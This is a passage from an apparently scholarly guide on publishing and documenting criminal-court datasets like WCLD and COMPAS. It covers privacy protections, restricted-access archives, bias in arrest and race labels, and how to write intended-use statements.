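Age bands alone do little to protect the smallest group. The last version protects people much better on these five columns, but researchers could no longer use it to compare counties or see what happened in the year a sentencing law changed. The linked cases and detailed offence classes would still make some defendants easy to pick out.

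Suppression means blanking out or deleting the rare combinations. Most of these combinations come from small groups. If WCLD's makers deleted every combination with fewer than ten rows, they would lose nearly all the Asian and Native American defendants, whose numbers are one of the dataset's main advantages over the COMPAS data.

Publishers can also add noise, meaning small random changes to the values or to statistics computed from them. Differential privacy is a mathematical framework for measuring how much privacy a person loses by being in a dataset. In its usual form, it ensures that any one person's presence changes the probability of any published result by at most a factor of e^ε, where a smaller ε means stronger protection.

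For example, suppose no defendant has more than four rows and a publisher wants to release a count with ε set to 1. The standard method adds random noise with an average size of four. That makes no practical difference to a count of 964,922 white defendants, but it swamps a count of one or two. Noise therefore suits published totals better than a file of individual cases with dozens of columns.

Synthetic data replace the real rows with artificial ones. The UK Ministry of Justice has released eight synthetic files that copy the structure of its court, prison and probation data but contain no real information about people or cases. Each has 25,000 rows, according to *Data First*, a page from ADR UK, which funds the ministry's programme. Researchers use the files to learn the layout and write their code before they get access to the real data. They can't use files this crude to test whether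 judges sentence one group more harshly than another. More faithful files might allow that, but the more closely they follow the real data, the more likely they are to reproduce details of real people.

All four remedies reduce what researchers can learn, especially about small groups. Many archives therefore keep the detail and restrict who can see it. The UK Data Service reserves its open tier for data that do not relate to individuals, that nobody could use to identify a person, or whose subjects have agreed to disclosure. WCLD meets none of these conditions.

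Restricting access is most valuable when the original records were never public. The Institute for Research on Poverty's *WADC Data Documentation* (2024) describes a resource that links criminal cases from Wisconsin's courts to records of imprisonment, child welfare, schooling and homelessness. Someone who re-identified a defendant in the linked data could learn that he had been in foster care, which no court website would show.

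### Restricted files at an American archive

The National Archive of Criminal Justice Data (NACJD) is part of ICPSR, a social-science data archive at the University of Michigan. When it receives a dataset, its staff assess how likely it is that someone could identify the people in it. NACJD's *Protecting Confidential Data at the National Archive of Criminal Justice Data* lists what they examine, including where the data came from, whether names and other direct identifiers have been removed, and whether addresses, dates or combinations of characteristics could still identify someone. The staff may merge categories or mask values to reduce the risk. If the risk remains and further changes would make the data unsuitable for research, they recommend restricted access.

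NACJD's *Access Mechanisms* describes the archive's four forms of restricted access. Researchers receive most restricted datasets by secure download, through a temporary link to password-protected files. For some studies, they must work on a remote server that prevents them from copying files to their own computers. The most sensitive data stay in a secure room in Ann Arbor, where staff monitor researchers while they work on a computer with no network connection. Staff check all results and handwritten notes before anything leaves the room. A few datasets are also available through an online tool that runs a limited range of analyses without showing individual records.

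These are roughly the steps for a secure download of data sponsored by the National Institute of Justice, the US Justice Department's research agency. They come mainly from NACJD's *Application Requirements*.

1. A lead researcher with a PhD or equivalent degree, and a post at a university or research institution, applies online and names everyone who will use the data.
2. The researcher explains why the project needs restricted data and chooses a storage plan, such as an encrypted external drive or a computer that is not connected to a network.
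3. The institution's ethics board reviews the request. It may declare the project exempt, but it must provide an official letter.
4. The researcher and someone with authority to sign contracts for the institution sign a data use agreement and a privacy certificate.
5. Once NACJD approves the application, everyone on the team signs a confidentiality pledge and the archive sends the data.
6. Under the terms NACJD described in 2021, access lasts two years. The researcher must then ask for an extension or destroy all copies and return a notarised statement confirming it.

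This process partly closes a gap in ethics review, since people who download an open file such as WCLD may never have to consult an ethics board. It also gives the archive someone to hold responsible if the data leak. After a download, NACJD depends on researchers to follow their storage plan, while the remote server and the secure room directly restrict what researchers can do.

The access requirements exclude many people with good reasons to look at the data. ProPublica's journalists would not have qualified through their jobs alone, although their audit of COMPAS began the public debate about risk scores. A defendants' group that wanted to check a local court would need an academic partner.

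Getting restricted access doesn't have to take long. CJARS, a separate University of Michigan project with records of more than 200 million criminal-justice events, runs its own remote server. It advertises a decision on proposals in under 30 days, instead of 12 to 18 months, and checks results in under ten working days.

### Data First in England and Wales

The UK Ministry of Justice began its Data First programme in 2019 and now offers researchers seven linked datasets, from the criminal, civil and family courts, prisons, probation and offender assessments. Researchers work with the data inside one of two secure services, the Secure Research Service of the Office for National Statistics (ONS) or the SAIL Databank, and the ministry never sends them the files.

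Before any researcher sees the records, Ministry staff link those that appear to belong to the same person by comparing names, birth dates, addresses and other details. The Ministry of Justice's *Data First* (2025), the programme's user guide, explains that staff then replace this personal information with "a meaningless identifier" that they generate for these datasets and that no court or prison system uses. They also replace the reference numbers from the original systems. The guide gives no technical details, but it describes the identifier more fully than the WCLD datasheet does.

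The programme follows the Five Safes, a set of principles common among secure research services:

- **People.** Researchers complete training and gain accreditation.
- **Projects.** Officials approve only ethical research with a clear public benefit.
- **Settings.** Researchers use the data only inside a secure service.
- **Outputs.** Staff check results before they leave the service.
- **Data.** The files contain no names or other direct identifiers.

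To use court data through the ONS, an accredited researcher applies to a panel at the courts service. For prison and probation data, two ministry bodies consider the request. The researcher must list and justify every variable. The Ministry of Justice's *Data sharing guidance for researchers seeking permission for secure access to data* (2025) suggests ways of asking for less, such as taking every third year or using broad ethnic groups instead of detailed codes. The Wisconsin example also used coarser categories, but here officials can adjust them to each project instead of settling on one version for everybody. The UK Statistics Authority's accreditation panel then gives final approval.

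The ministry expects its own decisions on prison and probation data to take one to three months once staff consider the application ready. Approved researchers can work in ONS rooms in Titchfield and Newport, which open on weekdays from nine to four, or in a SafePod, a small secure room with one workstation. Some can connect from their office or home if their institution has the right agreement with the ONS.

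The guidance sets a minimum of ten for any count in a published table, unless the researcher has written permission to go lower. At least two weeks before publication, researchers must also show the ministry anything they plan to publish. The ministry promises not to interfere with the findings except to meet its legal duties, such as data protection. Still, a scholar who criticises the prison service must ask the government for the data and show it the article before publication.

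Data First admits a wider range of applicants than NACJD. HMCTS's *HM Courts and Tribunals Service Data Access Panel* invites proposals from public bodies, companies, charities and universities. The ministry also consults a panel of organisations that represent people who have been through the justice system, and it publishes a register of approved projects. Outsiders can use the register to see who is using the data and why, which they cannot do for an open download.

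Machine-learning researchers may find the secure service awkward to use. It provides Python and R, and researchers can ask to bring in their own code, but in May 2025 the ONS could not import packages from public code repositories such as GitHub. A team testing a new fairness method might spend longer getting its software approved than running the experiment.

Partly for such reasons, far fewer people use these systems than use open files. The Ministry of Justice's *Data First (Splink)* reports that the programme has supported around 40 projects. The survey of fairness research found twice as many articles that used the COMPAS data. Many of those articles had little to do with criminal justice, though, so losing some of that use might not matter much.

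### The NeurIPS rule on public data

Researchers who restrict access may have trouble publishing a dataset paper at NeurIPS. In its 2026 call for the Evaluations and Datasets track, NeurIPS required authors to make accepted datasets public by the deadline for the final paper or risk removal from the conference and its proceedings. Authors could keep a dataset private during review, but reviewers had to be able to open it without asking the lead researcher personally.

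The rule has good reasons behind it. Other scientists can't check a result if they can't get the data, and an author who handles requests by email can ignore critics. WCLD's offer to supply the county key on request has this weakness, because it leaves the decision to the people whose work an applicant may want to challenge.

NeurIPS makes an exception for gated access, which means releasing data only to users who apply, identify themselves and accept conditions. In its answers to authors' questions, NeurIPS (2026) allowed this where the public good requires it, such as for ethically sensitive medical data. The access procedure must already exist, be open to a large section of the public and give a rapid response, and someone must guarantee to maintain it for many years. The model is PhysioNet, a medical-data service open to anyone who learns how to handle data about people and agrees to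 its rules. NeurIPS had a similar exception in 2025. Its hosting guidelines also permit a stricter licence for sensitive data, provided it is as open as possible.

Criminal records are sensitive enough to make a good case for NeurIPS's exception, but the existing archives may not meet its conditions. NACJD can credibly promise to keep data for many years, though only teams led by established researchers can use its secure downloads. Data First accepts more kinds of applicants, but its approvals take several months, which is hardly a rapid response. NeurIPS also warned authors not to use the exception to shield data behind a data transfer agreement, and NACJD's contract with each institution looks much like one.

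Another problem is how to give anonymous reviewers access to a gated dataset. NeurIPS suggested that authors set up an account and share the login with the reviewers. But the National Archive of Criminal Justice Data (NACJD) requires every user to be named in the application and to sign a pledge, so a shared login would break the terms that protect the people in the data.

Researchers can avoid the conflict by not presenting the data as their contribution. The hosting rules cover only papers that introduce new datasets, so a team could study sentencing inside a secure service and submit the analysis alone. If the dataset is the paper's main contribution, the team could publish a coarse version and deposit the detailed one with an archive. NeurIPS accepts a similar arrangement for benchmarks with a private test set, as long as the public portion is the main contribution.

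For WCLD, the open version could use age bands, periods and regions, and omit the neighbourhood figures, the judge codes and the code that links a person's cases. The team would also need to check the remaining columns for rare combinations. Researchers who study judges or counties would have to apply for the full file. Those who only want to compare fairness methods could usually use the open version, because they seldom need a defendant's exact age or county.

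## Documenting what the labels measure

Even the most detailed criminal-justice dataset doesn't show who committed a crime. WCLD's recidivism columns record whether someone with the same name and date of birth came before Wisconsin's courts again, and its race column records what an official wrote down. A limitation statement for such a dataset has to explain how the outcome, the group labels and the sample can differ from what they are taken to represent.

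In the statement, the dataset's makers should specify which event counts as the outcome, when the follow-up period starts and ends, and which people had no opportunity to reoffend. They should report who assigned race and similar labels, and how they handled records that disagreed. They should explain which decisions by police, prosecutors and judges put people in the sample or kept them out, and which records the makers themselves dropped. They should also estimate the size of each fault where they can, because users can't act on a general warning that the data may contain bias.

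### Proxy labels and selective labels

A proxy label is a recorded event, such as an arrest, that stands in for something unobserved, such as an offence. Suppose courts release 1,000 people in each of two groups, A and B, and 400 in each group commit one offence within two years. Police arrest half the offenders in group A but a quarter of those in group B. The dataset then shows a recidivism rate of 20% for group A and 10% for group B, and a model that fits the data perfectly will rate group A as twice as risky.

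Fairness tests can go wrong too, because they rely on the same labels. Suppose a model correctly flags the 400 people in each group who offend and nobody else. An auditor with only arrest data would count a false positive whenever the model flagged someone the police did not arrest. The false positive rate would be 25% in group A (200 of the 800 people without an arrest) and 33% in group B (300 of 900), so the auditor would wrongly conclude that the model is biased against group B.

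Selective labels are outcomes that researchers can observe only for some people because an earlier decision, such as detention, made the rest unobservable. For example, judges might detain 200 people in group A, of whom 160 would have offended if released, and 100 people in group B, of whom 40 would have.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---:|---:|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would offend if free | 400 (40%) | 400 (40%) |
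| In detention | 200 | 100 |
| Free | 800 | 900 |
| Free and offend | 240 (30%) | 360 (40%) |
| Arrests | 120 | 90 |
| Recorded recidivism among free people | 15% | 10% |
| Recorded recidivism if detained people count as non-recidivists | 12% | 9% |

The recorded gap has shrunk from ten percentage points to five, even though the police have not become more even-handed. It shrinks to three if the dataset's creators code detained people as not having reoffended.

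If the dataset's makers knew what share of each group's offences led to arrest, they could divide arrests by that share to estimate offences, giving 240 in group A (120 / 0.5) and 360 in group B (90 / 0.25). Group B would then look more dangerous, with 40% of its released members offending compared with 30% in group A. Those figures are accurate for the people judges released, but not for the groups as a whole. To correct for detention, the makers would also need to know what the detained people would have done if released.

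### How well arrests measure offending

Criminologists have known about this problem since at least the 1960s, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025). Yet *Algorithmic Bias in Criminal Risk Assessment* (Neil and Zanger-Tishler, 2024) reviewed the research and found that most tests for bias in risk assessment instruments still treated arrests as an unbiased measure of offending. Few researchers had tried to measure how much bias this causes.

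Some researchers test instruments only on arrests for violent crimes, where police have less discretion. In *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) checked whether those arrests are a better measure of offending, using police reports from 16 states between 2007 and 2016. They kept incidents with one victim and one offender, each recorded as black or white. Police arrested 56% of the white offenders and 42% of the black offenders, the reverse of the gap critics of arrest data usually expect. For robbery the figures were 36% and 19%, but for rape they were nearly equal, at 27% and 25%.

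Much of the racial difference in arrest rates came from where the crimes happened. In Memphis, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest, and 89% of the offenders were black. In the Nashville area, 54% led to an arrest, and 57% of the offenders were black. Within each area, police arrested black and white offenders at similar rates. A model trained on Tennessee's arrests would therefore tend to underestimate assaults in Memphis. The arrest rate there may be lower because police put less effort into cases with black victims, or because residents who distrust the police cooperate less, but the data don't show which. The data also omit crimes that nobody reported.

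Police mostly discover drug offences and drink-driving by stopping people. In *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System*, Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023) estimated from a national survey that, among men who admitted the same offences, police were more likely to arrest black and Hispanic men than white men. To see how this disparity affects risk scores, they took 10,000 people from the court records of Harris County, Texas. They used national surveys to estimate how many offences each demographic group had committed without an arrest, and assigned these offences to its members at random, giving more to people with longer arrest records. Then they scored everyone with four risk-assessment instruments already in use.

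Black people scored higher than white people of similar age, the same sex and similar arrest records, by 0.5 to 2.8% of the instrument's scale. When the researchers matched people on the partly simulated crime records instead of arrest records, the gap was 4.5 to 11%. Evaluators often make only the first comparison. According to *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026), many rearrest tools have passed as objective because they give the same score to two people of the same age and gender with the same arrest record.

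The larger gap depends on assumptions. Zilka and colleagues applied national arrest rates to one Texas county, and nobody has data showing how hidden offences are split between people with long and short records. When they varied their assumptions, the result for black and white people held up fairly well, but the result for Hispanic people did not.

Together these studies suggest that no single correction would fit a file like WCLD. Drink-driving, driving after losing a licence and drug possession make up about 32% of its cases, and police find most such offences themselves. For thefts and batteries, police rely more on victims' reports. WCLD counts convictions, so its labels also depend on the decisions of prosecutors and courts.

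The makers of a dataset or instrument choose the proxy it uses, and they should defend that choice. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) attributes the bias in COMPAS to "the human decision to use rearrest as a proxy for reoffending".

### Errors in the race field, covariates and sampling

Fairness researchers usually divide a dataset into the outcome *Y*, a protected attribute *A* such as race, and covariates *X*, the other facts a model uses. They treat the rows as draws from one fixed distribution *D*, written (*X*, *A*, *Y*) ~ *D*. *It's COMPASlicated* (Bao, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) examines each of these parts for data on pretrial risk and finds problems in all of them.

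Besides rearrest, pretrial instruments commonly predict failure to appear in court. Judges may detain someone who is likely to flee, but the usual label covers every missed hearing, including those people miss because they can't get off work or have no transport. It also ignores the hearings a person attended. These errors are likely to vary with race and class.

The race field has problems even when it is filled in. Bao and colleagues cite a study in which officers recorded people's race inconsistently, except for those they had designated as black. The COMPAS data list Hispanic as a race instead of an ethnicity and have no category for Pacific Islanders.

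Criminal history is a covariate that brings the effects of earlier policing into the model. Bao's team quotes the legal scholar Sandra Mayson on her time as a public defender in New Orleans, where police arrested black men so often for trivial things that three past arrests were much less informative about a black man than about a white man. Dataset makers must also make choices that few users will know about, including whether to count convictions for conduct that has since become legal and whether to remove missed hearings from the record after some time.

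Adding covariates to a model trained on arrests can make its predictions of offending worse. Suppose people in two neighbourhoods commit an average of two offences every two years, and individual rates in both follow a gamma distribution with shape 2. Police make an arrest for half of the offences in one neighbourhood and a quarter in the other. One man from each neighbourhood has been arrested twice in the past two years. Over the next two years, the man from the heavily policed neighbourhood will commit 2.7 offences on average and have 1.3 arrests, while the other man will commit 3.2 offences and have 0.8 arrests. If the model includes neighbourhood as a covariate, it will give the first man a higher score, although he is expected to commit fewer offences.

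Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, derived a rule for such cases. A model's designer should leave out a feature if, given the other features, it is correlated with the proxy and the true outcome in opposite directions. The nine neighbourhood columns in WCLD are obvious candidates for exclusion, but users can't apply the test with WCLD alone because it doesn't include the true outcome.

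Finally, pretrial files contain only people whom the police arrested, and researchers can observe whether someone is rearrested only if a judge released them. A reform that changes whom police arrest also changes who appears in later files. Statisticians have proposed corrections for several of these errors, but Bao and colleagues point out that the corrections are hard to calibrate without a reliable record of who offended.

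### Faults in the COMPAS data

Bao's team lists four more specific faults in the COMPAS data. ProPublica counted both medium and high scores as predictions of reoffending, and a different threshold would have produced different error rates. The two-year follow-up includes arrests after the original case closed, so it covers a longer period than is relevant to a pretrial decision. The range of scores is restricted, which makes it harder to judge how well COMPAS separates people across its whole scale. ProPublica also used different follow-up periods for people who reoffended and people who did not.

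In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, Barenstein measured the effect of the unequal follow-up. ProPublica's criminal records ended around 1 April 2016, so only people the county scored by 1 April 2014 could have two full years of follow-up. The journalists applied that cut-off to people with no new arrest, but kept everyone who was rearrested within two years, even if the county scored them as late as December 2014. As a result, 998 people are in the file only because they were rearrested. Barenstein removed them and recalculated the main statistics, using the full two-year file rather than the version filtered to 6,172 people.

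| | ProPublica's file | After correction |
|---|---:|---:|
| People | 7,214 | 6,216 |
| Two-year recidivism rate | 45.1% | 36.2% |
| Share of people with medium or high scores who reoffended | 61% | 52% |
| Share of people with low scores who did not reoffend | 69% | 76% |
| False positive rate, black defendants | 44.8% | 44.8% |
| False positive rate, white defendants | 23.5% | 23.5% |

ProPublica's best-known finding therefore still holds. The false positive rate is the share of people with no recorded reoffence whom a model labels as likely to reoffend, so the mistake does not affect it, because it added only people who did reoffend. The false negative rate barely changes, because the 998 extra people had much the same scores as the other recidivists.

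The mistake has a greater effect on studies that use the file to estimate how often defendants reoffend or what a given score means. Northpointe had defended COMPAS by citing the share of people with higher scores who did not reoffend, which rises from 39% to 48% after the correction. The company analysed the same file and did not notice the mistake. The correction does not fix the proxy problem, since people with no new arrest may still have offended.

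### WCLD's recidivism columns

Convicted people may spend part of the follow-up period in custody, where they can't commit an offence in the community. Ash and colleagues had no records of when people left jail or prison, so they used the sentence to decide whose outcome to count. They offer two versions of the general recidivism label.

- **180-day cut-off.** The column records a new offence within two years of judgment. If the sentence is longer than 180 days, the outcome is missing.
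- **Two-year cut-off.** The column includes sentences of up to two years and extends the follow-up by the length of the sentence.

Neither version measures how long people were free. Under the first, someone who serves a full 170-day sentence has about 560 days in which to reoffend, while someone on probation has 730. Under the second, someone who leaves nine months into an 18-month sentence has 33 months at liberty, compared with 24 for someone on probation. Ash and colleagues acknowledge that the second method adds more bias because it depends even more on the judge's decision.

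The sentence length may be too low. The team used the number of jail days, or days in a house of correction if the jail figure was zero. If a defendant received jail sentences on several charges on the same date, they took the longest, which understates the total when the terms run consecutively. They do not mention state prison terms in this calculation. If the jail figure omits them, WCLD may count someone who spent both years in prison as a person who did not reoffend. The documentation should state whether prison terms are included before anyone relies on either column.

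Under the first definition, the outcome is missing for 12.9% of African American cases and 6.7% of Caucasian cases. Dropping these rows removes the people with the longest sentences and a larger share of black defendants than of white ones. The second definition reduces the figures to 8.2% and 3.7%, but the rate for black defendants is then more than twice the rate for white defendants.

To see how much the missing outcomes could matter, a user can calculate the lowest possible recidivism rate for each group by assuming that nobody with a missing outcome would have reoffended, and the highest by assuming that all of them would have. The table gives both rates for the 180-day version.

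| Racial group in the official record | Missing | Recorded rate without missing cases | Lowest possible rate | Highest possible rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| White | 6.7% | 40.3% | 37.6% | 44.3% |
| Black | 12.9% | 46.4% | 40.5% | 53.3% |
| Hispanic | 6.5% | 38.8% | 36.2% | 42.8% |
| Native American | 6.9% | 56.5% | 52.6% | 59.5% |
| Asian | 7.7% | 37.8% | 34.9% | 42.6% |

The recorded gap between black and white defendants is 6.1 points. Depending on the missing cases, it could be anywhere from 15.7 points to −3.9, where a negative gap means a higher rate for white defendants. The extremes are unlikely, but the size of the gap depends on an assumption about the missing cases that users can't check. The rate for Native American defendants is above the white rate under every such assumption.

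Ash and colleagues found that recorded recidivism fell over the years, but part of the decline may come from how they built WCLD. Someone convicted in late 2018 who offended again in late 2020 might well have been awaiting trial when the team finished collecting data in February 2021. If the dataset counts only new cases that end in conviction, that person appears as a non-recidivist.

### WCLD's race labels

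*Race and Ethnicity (Mis)measurement in the U.S. Criminal Justice System* (Finlay, Luh and Mueller-Smith, 2024) measures how often race labels recorded by justice agencies, like those in WCLD, disagree with other records. It links criminal records from several states to Census Bureau data, in which most people's race was reported by themselves or a family member. The labels disagreed for 17% of defendants in felony and misdemeanour cases. Officials usually recorded black and white people correctly but often mislabelled people who were Hispanic, Asian, Pacific Islander or Native American.

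Finlay and colleagues also interviewed people who manage justice records. Courts typically copy the entry from the police incident report, where the officer usually recorded their own impression of the suspect. Agencies seldom correct it because they see changes as legally or administratively burdensome. The 17% is not an estimate for Wisconsin, and places with more Hispanic or Native American residents tend to label those groups more accurately. Still, the labels are probably least reliable for the small groups that WCLD covers better than the COMPAS data do.

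The way Ash and colleagues handled conflicting race labels could make this worse. About 5% of defendants appear as Caucasian in some cases and as one other race in others. For the fairness results, the team assigned them to the other race. Only someone with at least two cases can have conflicting labels, so the rule moves repeat defendants out of the white group into smaller ones. That raises the smaller groups' recorded recidivism and may explain part of the high rate for Native American defendants. Users can test this with a separate column that lists every race recorded for a defendant.

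### Who and what the file leaves out

Ash and colleagues removed dismissed cases from WCLD and made no use of them, so a dismissed charge seems to count neither as a prior offence nor as recidivism. This makes WCLD a poor guide to pretrial risk, because a judge setting bail must assess everyone charged and can't know whose case will later be dismissed.

WCLD also misses offences outside Wisconsin. If a defendant from Superior crosses the bridge to Duluth, Minnesota, and steals a car, the dataset shows no recidivism. The error is probably larger near the state's borders, but the team could not measure it.

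Linking cases by name and date of birth can also miss repeat defendants. A woman who changes her surname when she marries may look like a first-time defendant in her next case, and her earlier case will show no reoffence. The team may also have undercounted prior offences in older cases because the courts' early records are sparse. Expungement, a legal order that removes or seals a criminal record, hides further convictions. Under the Director of State Courts' *Policy on Disclosure of Public Information Over the Internet*, the public website does not show that an expunged conviction ever existed.

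### Violence labels from GPT-4

To record violent recidivism, the team had to decide which of about 45,000 charge descriptions referred to violent crimes. They gave GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, 50 descriptions at a time with a definition from the FBI's crime statistics, and asked it for a short explanation and a label for each. The work cost about $150, including trial runs.

Ash and colleagues had no correct answers to compare the labels with, so they did not measure accuracy. They noticed that GPT-4 struggled with abbreviations and vague descriptions. It sometimes gave the same description different labels on different attempts, with a plausible explanation each time. They settled a very small fraction of these conflicts by hand and warned that others probably remain.

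The prompt also defines violent crime in two conflicting ways. It limits the term to murder, rape, robbery and aggravated assault, but then describes violent crimes as offences involving force or the threat of force. Ordinary battery fits only the second definition. Misdemeanour battery accounts for about 92,000 WCLD cases, so the labels given to a few common offence descriptions could greatly change the amount of recorded violence.

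The team published GPT-4's labels and explanations, which makes it fairly easy to check their accuracy. Two Wisconsin criminal lawyers could independently label a random sample of 500 charges, then resolve their disagreements. If GPT-4's labels matched the lawyers' final answers 95% of the time, the margin of error would be about two percentage points. The sample should come from all the charges in the court records rather than a list of unique descriptions, because a mistake on a common description affects more charges. A newer model would probably make fewer mistakes, but it would need the same check.

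### Which questions WCLD can still answer

WCLD is more reliable on what courts did with convicted people than on what those people did afterwards. For each fault, the table lists which research it invalidates and which is still sound.

| Fault | Research it spoils | Research that survives |
|---|---|---|
| A court record stands in for an offence | How much crime each group commits | Who returns to Wisconsin's courts |
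| Time served is unknown | Whether jail or probation better prevents reoffending | How judges choose between jail and probation |
| Outcomes are missing after long sentences | The exact racial gap in recidivism, and risk after serious offences | Recorded returns to court after short sentences or probation |
| Dismissed cases are absent | Pretrial risk, charging and dismissal | Differences between judges in sentencing convicted people |
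| Officials supplied the race labels | Precise error rates for Hispanic, Asian and Native American defendants | Most black–white comparisons of sentences, and how officials' labels conflict |
| Offences in other states are absent | Recidivism in border counties compared with the rest of the state | Sentencing differences between counties |
| Name changes break the links between cases | Differences in recidivism between men and women | Sentencing studies that don't use criminal history |
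| Early and expunged records are missing | Long-term trends in defendants' criminal histories | Yearly changes in the mix of convictions, with a caveat about expungement |
| Nobody measured the accuracy of the violence labels | Rates of violent recidivism | Studies that use the courts' own offence categories |

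## Writing the statement of intended use and limits

Most people who download a court dataset will not check its labels before using it. They depend on its makers to tell them, for example, that it suits a study of sentencing but not of pretrial risk, and that nobody should use it to decide how long a defendant stays in prison. The makers can help readers understand why a use is ruled out by listing intended uses and limitations on the same page, so that each ban appears with the flaw in the data that explains it.

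A complete statement has seven parts.

1. The purpose, meaning the question the makers wanted the data to answer. "For research" is too vague to help anyone.
2. The permitted users, and whether they need a particular job or an approved application.
3. The research questions that the data can support.
4. The claims that the data can't support, even if the columns seem to invite them. A user who sees race next to recidivism will be tempted to work out which groups commit more crime.
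5. The forbidden uses, each with its reason.
6. The conditions under which the makers would reconsider a ban, so that users don't decide for themselves that a newer method has solved the problem.
7. A contact who can answer questions about borderline uses and deal with reports of misuse.

Dataset makers often leave out the reasons for a limit, but users need them for cases nobody foresaw. Suppose a statement forbids using the data to build bail tools because the outcome column reflects policing as well as behaviour. A probation department that wants to rank its clients by risk can see that the same objection applies, although the statement never mentions probation.

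### The datasheet questions

In *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed a standard set of questions for dataset makers. They worried, among other things, that people would train models on data that did not match the setting where the models were used, and they listed criminal justice among the fields where this mismatch can be especially serious. Their questions about sensitive content, consent, impact and unsuitable tasks matter most for an intended-use statement.

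One question in the template is whether a dataset contains anything that might count as sensitive. The copy Microsoft hosts lists examples, including racial or ethnic origin, location, financial data and criminal history. WCLD has a race column, census figures for each defendant's neighbourhood and several columns on earlier offences, so the answer should be yes.

Ash and colleagues instead wrote that some information in the original court records might be sensitive, and that they had removed the direct identifiers from the published file. They used almost the same words to answer the previous question, which asked whether anyone could identify the people in the data. But a criminal record is sensitive even without a name, partly because someone may later work out whose it is. An ethics board that relied on their answer could conclude that nothing sensitive was left in the file.

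The team had copied the question without its examples, which may explain the slip. Fabris and colleagues also left the examples out of their datasheet for the COMPAS data, yet they named race, criminal history, full name and date of birth.

The template's consent questions cover whether the people in the data knew about the collection, agreed to it and could later withdraw consent. For court records, the answer is nearly always no. Ash's team did not know the answer. Fabris and colleagues answered "likely no" and added that public arrest and conviction records typically damage people socially and financially. Their answer is more useful because it shows users what is at stake for people who had no say in the collection.

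The impact question is whether anyone has analysed how the dataset and its use could affect the people in it. Ash's team treated this as another question about exposure and pointed to the information they had removed. But even with names removed, a man with a 2012 conviction in WCLD who returns to court could receive a risk score from a tool trained partly on his own earlier case. A proper answer would cover harm from models trained on the data as well as harm from exposure. Fabris and colleagues knew of no impact analysis for the COMPAS data.

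The last of the template's four topics is whether there are tasks for which nobody should use the dataset. It is the only one that calls for a ban.

### How Zilka and colleagues changed the template

Zilka and colleagues drafted their 15 datasheets with the standard template, then adapted the questions for criminal justice and revised the datasheets to match. They thought most of the original questions were suitable but wanted to capture biases common in this field, such as those in records of ethnicity.

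Their version includes a question about who supplied the race and ethnicity labels, which could be the person concerned, an officer going by appearance, or an analyst guessing from names. Other questions cover whether the dataset has a label that users are likely to try to predict, such as recidivism, and whether its creator is a law-enforcement body, a government body or an academic team. The question on sensitive data now begins with criminal history, so WCLD's makers would have found it hard to overlook.

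In other respects the new template is a weaker guide to use. Its question about what other tasks the data could serve gives "predicting recidivism" as a possible answer. It also no longer includes the question about tasks for which nobody should use the data. It still has a broader question about which features of the data could lead to unfair treatment or other harm and what users could do about them, but a dataset's makers can answer that at length without forbidding any use.

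Zilka and colleagues probably didn't mean to suggest that every use is acceptable, since their paper condemns training harmful algorithms on these datasets. They invite changes to the template through GitHub, and someone should propose restoring the missing question.

### The WCLD and COMPAS statements compared

Ash and colleagues dealt with unsuitable tasks for the WCLD data in one sentence: "The dataset should not be used for purposes other than academic research." Fabris and colleagues wrote that nobody should use the COMPAS data to "train and deploy" risk assessment instruments for the courts. The WCLD sentence restricts the setting in which people may use the data, while the COMPAS sentence restricts what they may build with it. The table applies both restrictions to invented cases.

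| Proposed use | WCLD wording | COMPAS wording |
|---|---|---|
| A company sells courts a sentencing tool trained on the data | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| A university team builds a free sentencing tool, and a county tries it on real defendants as part of the study | Unclear | Forbidden |
| A researcher trains a risk model to test a fairness method and never deploys it | Allowed | Unclear |
| A newspaper checks whether judges treat similar defendants differently | Forbidden | Allowed |
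| A screening firm uses the data to help landlords reject tenants | Forbidden | Not covered |

The WCLD wording is clear about companies, but it could allow the county's experiment, one of the most harmful uses in the table. It also excludes the newspaper. ProPublica's audit of COMPAS was journalism, so its reporters would not have been allowed to do similar work with WCLD.

The WCLD sentence doesn't include a reason either. Elsewhere in the paper, Ash and colleagues acknowledge "well-founded ethical concerns" about predicting recidivism and point out that convictions do not accurately represent criminality. They ask researchers to remember such problems when drawing conclusions. But they never prohibit using the data in bail or sentencing decisions, and their account of intended uses mentions sentencing only as something to study. A county official who read the whole paper would learn that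 recidivism prediction is controversial, but would have to infer that the makers didn't want the county to do it.

Fabris and colleagues give several reasons for their ban. The data come from one county, and ProPublica's processing mistake inflates the recidivism rate. The file doesn't clearly show who was detained before trial. The records probably reflect past bias in criminal justice, and the use of automated risk scores before trial is disputed.

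A better dataset would remove some of these objections. WCLD covers 72 counties and 19 years, so someone who took the COMPAS warning to be mainly about size and errors could conclude that WCLD was the solution. But cleaning the data cannot change the fact that police and courts produced the labels. The statement should give this objection first, then the repairable faults.

The wording also leaves the scope of the ban unclear. Two questions earlier, Fabris and colleagues wrote that the data could be used to train new recidivism risk assessment tools. The two answers are consistent only if the ban is limited to tools that someone later deploys, and a researcher has to guess whether they meant this. Fabris and colleagues also cite Bao and colleagues' advice to avoid demonstrating new fairness methods on the COMPAS data, without saying whether they agree.

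Finally, Fabris and colleagues did not make the dataset. They published their advice years after ProPublica released the file, and people who use the data never agreed to follow that advice. By their account, ProPublica's own terms forbid selling the data or republishing the whole file and require credit in publications, but none of these conditions concerns risk assessment.

A new statement should name the forbidden use, as the COMPAS datasheet does. As with WCLD, the dataset's makers should issue the statement and ask users to accept it when they download the file.

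### Metadata that NeurIPS required in 2026

Documentation is easily separated from the data it describes. A user may get the file from a colleague or a code library and never open the paper. Croissant is a standard format for describing a dataset to software, and Croissant RAI (for "responsible AI") adds fields for limits, biases and uses. Jain, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI*, explained that most existing documentation is hard for software to process because it is prose without a standard structure. Labelled fields let search engines and machine-learning tools find the same information whichever site hosts the data.

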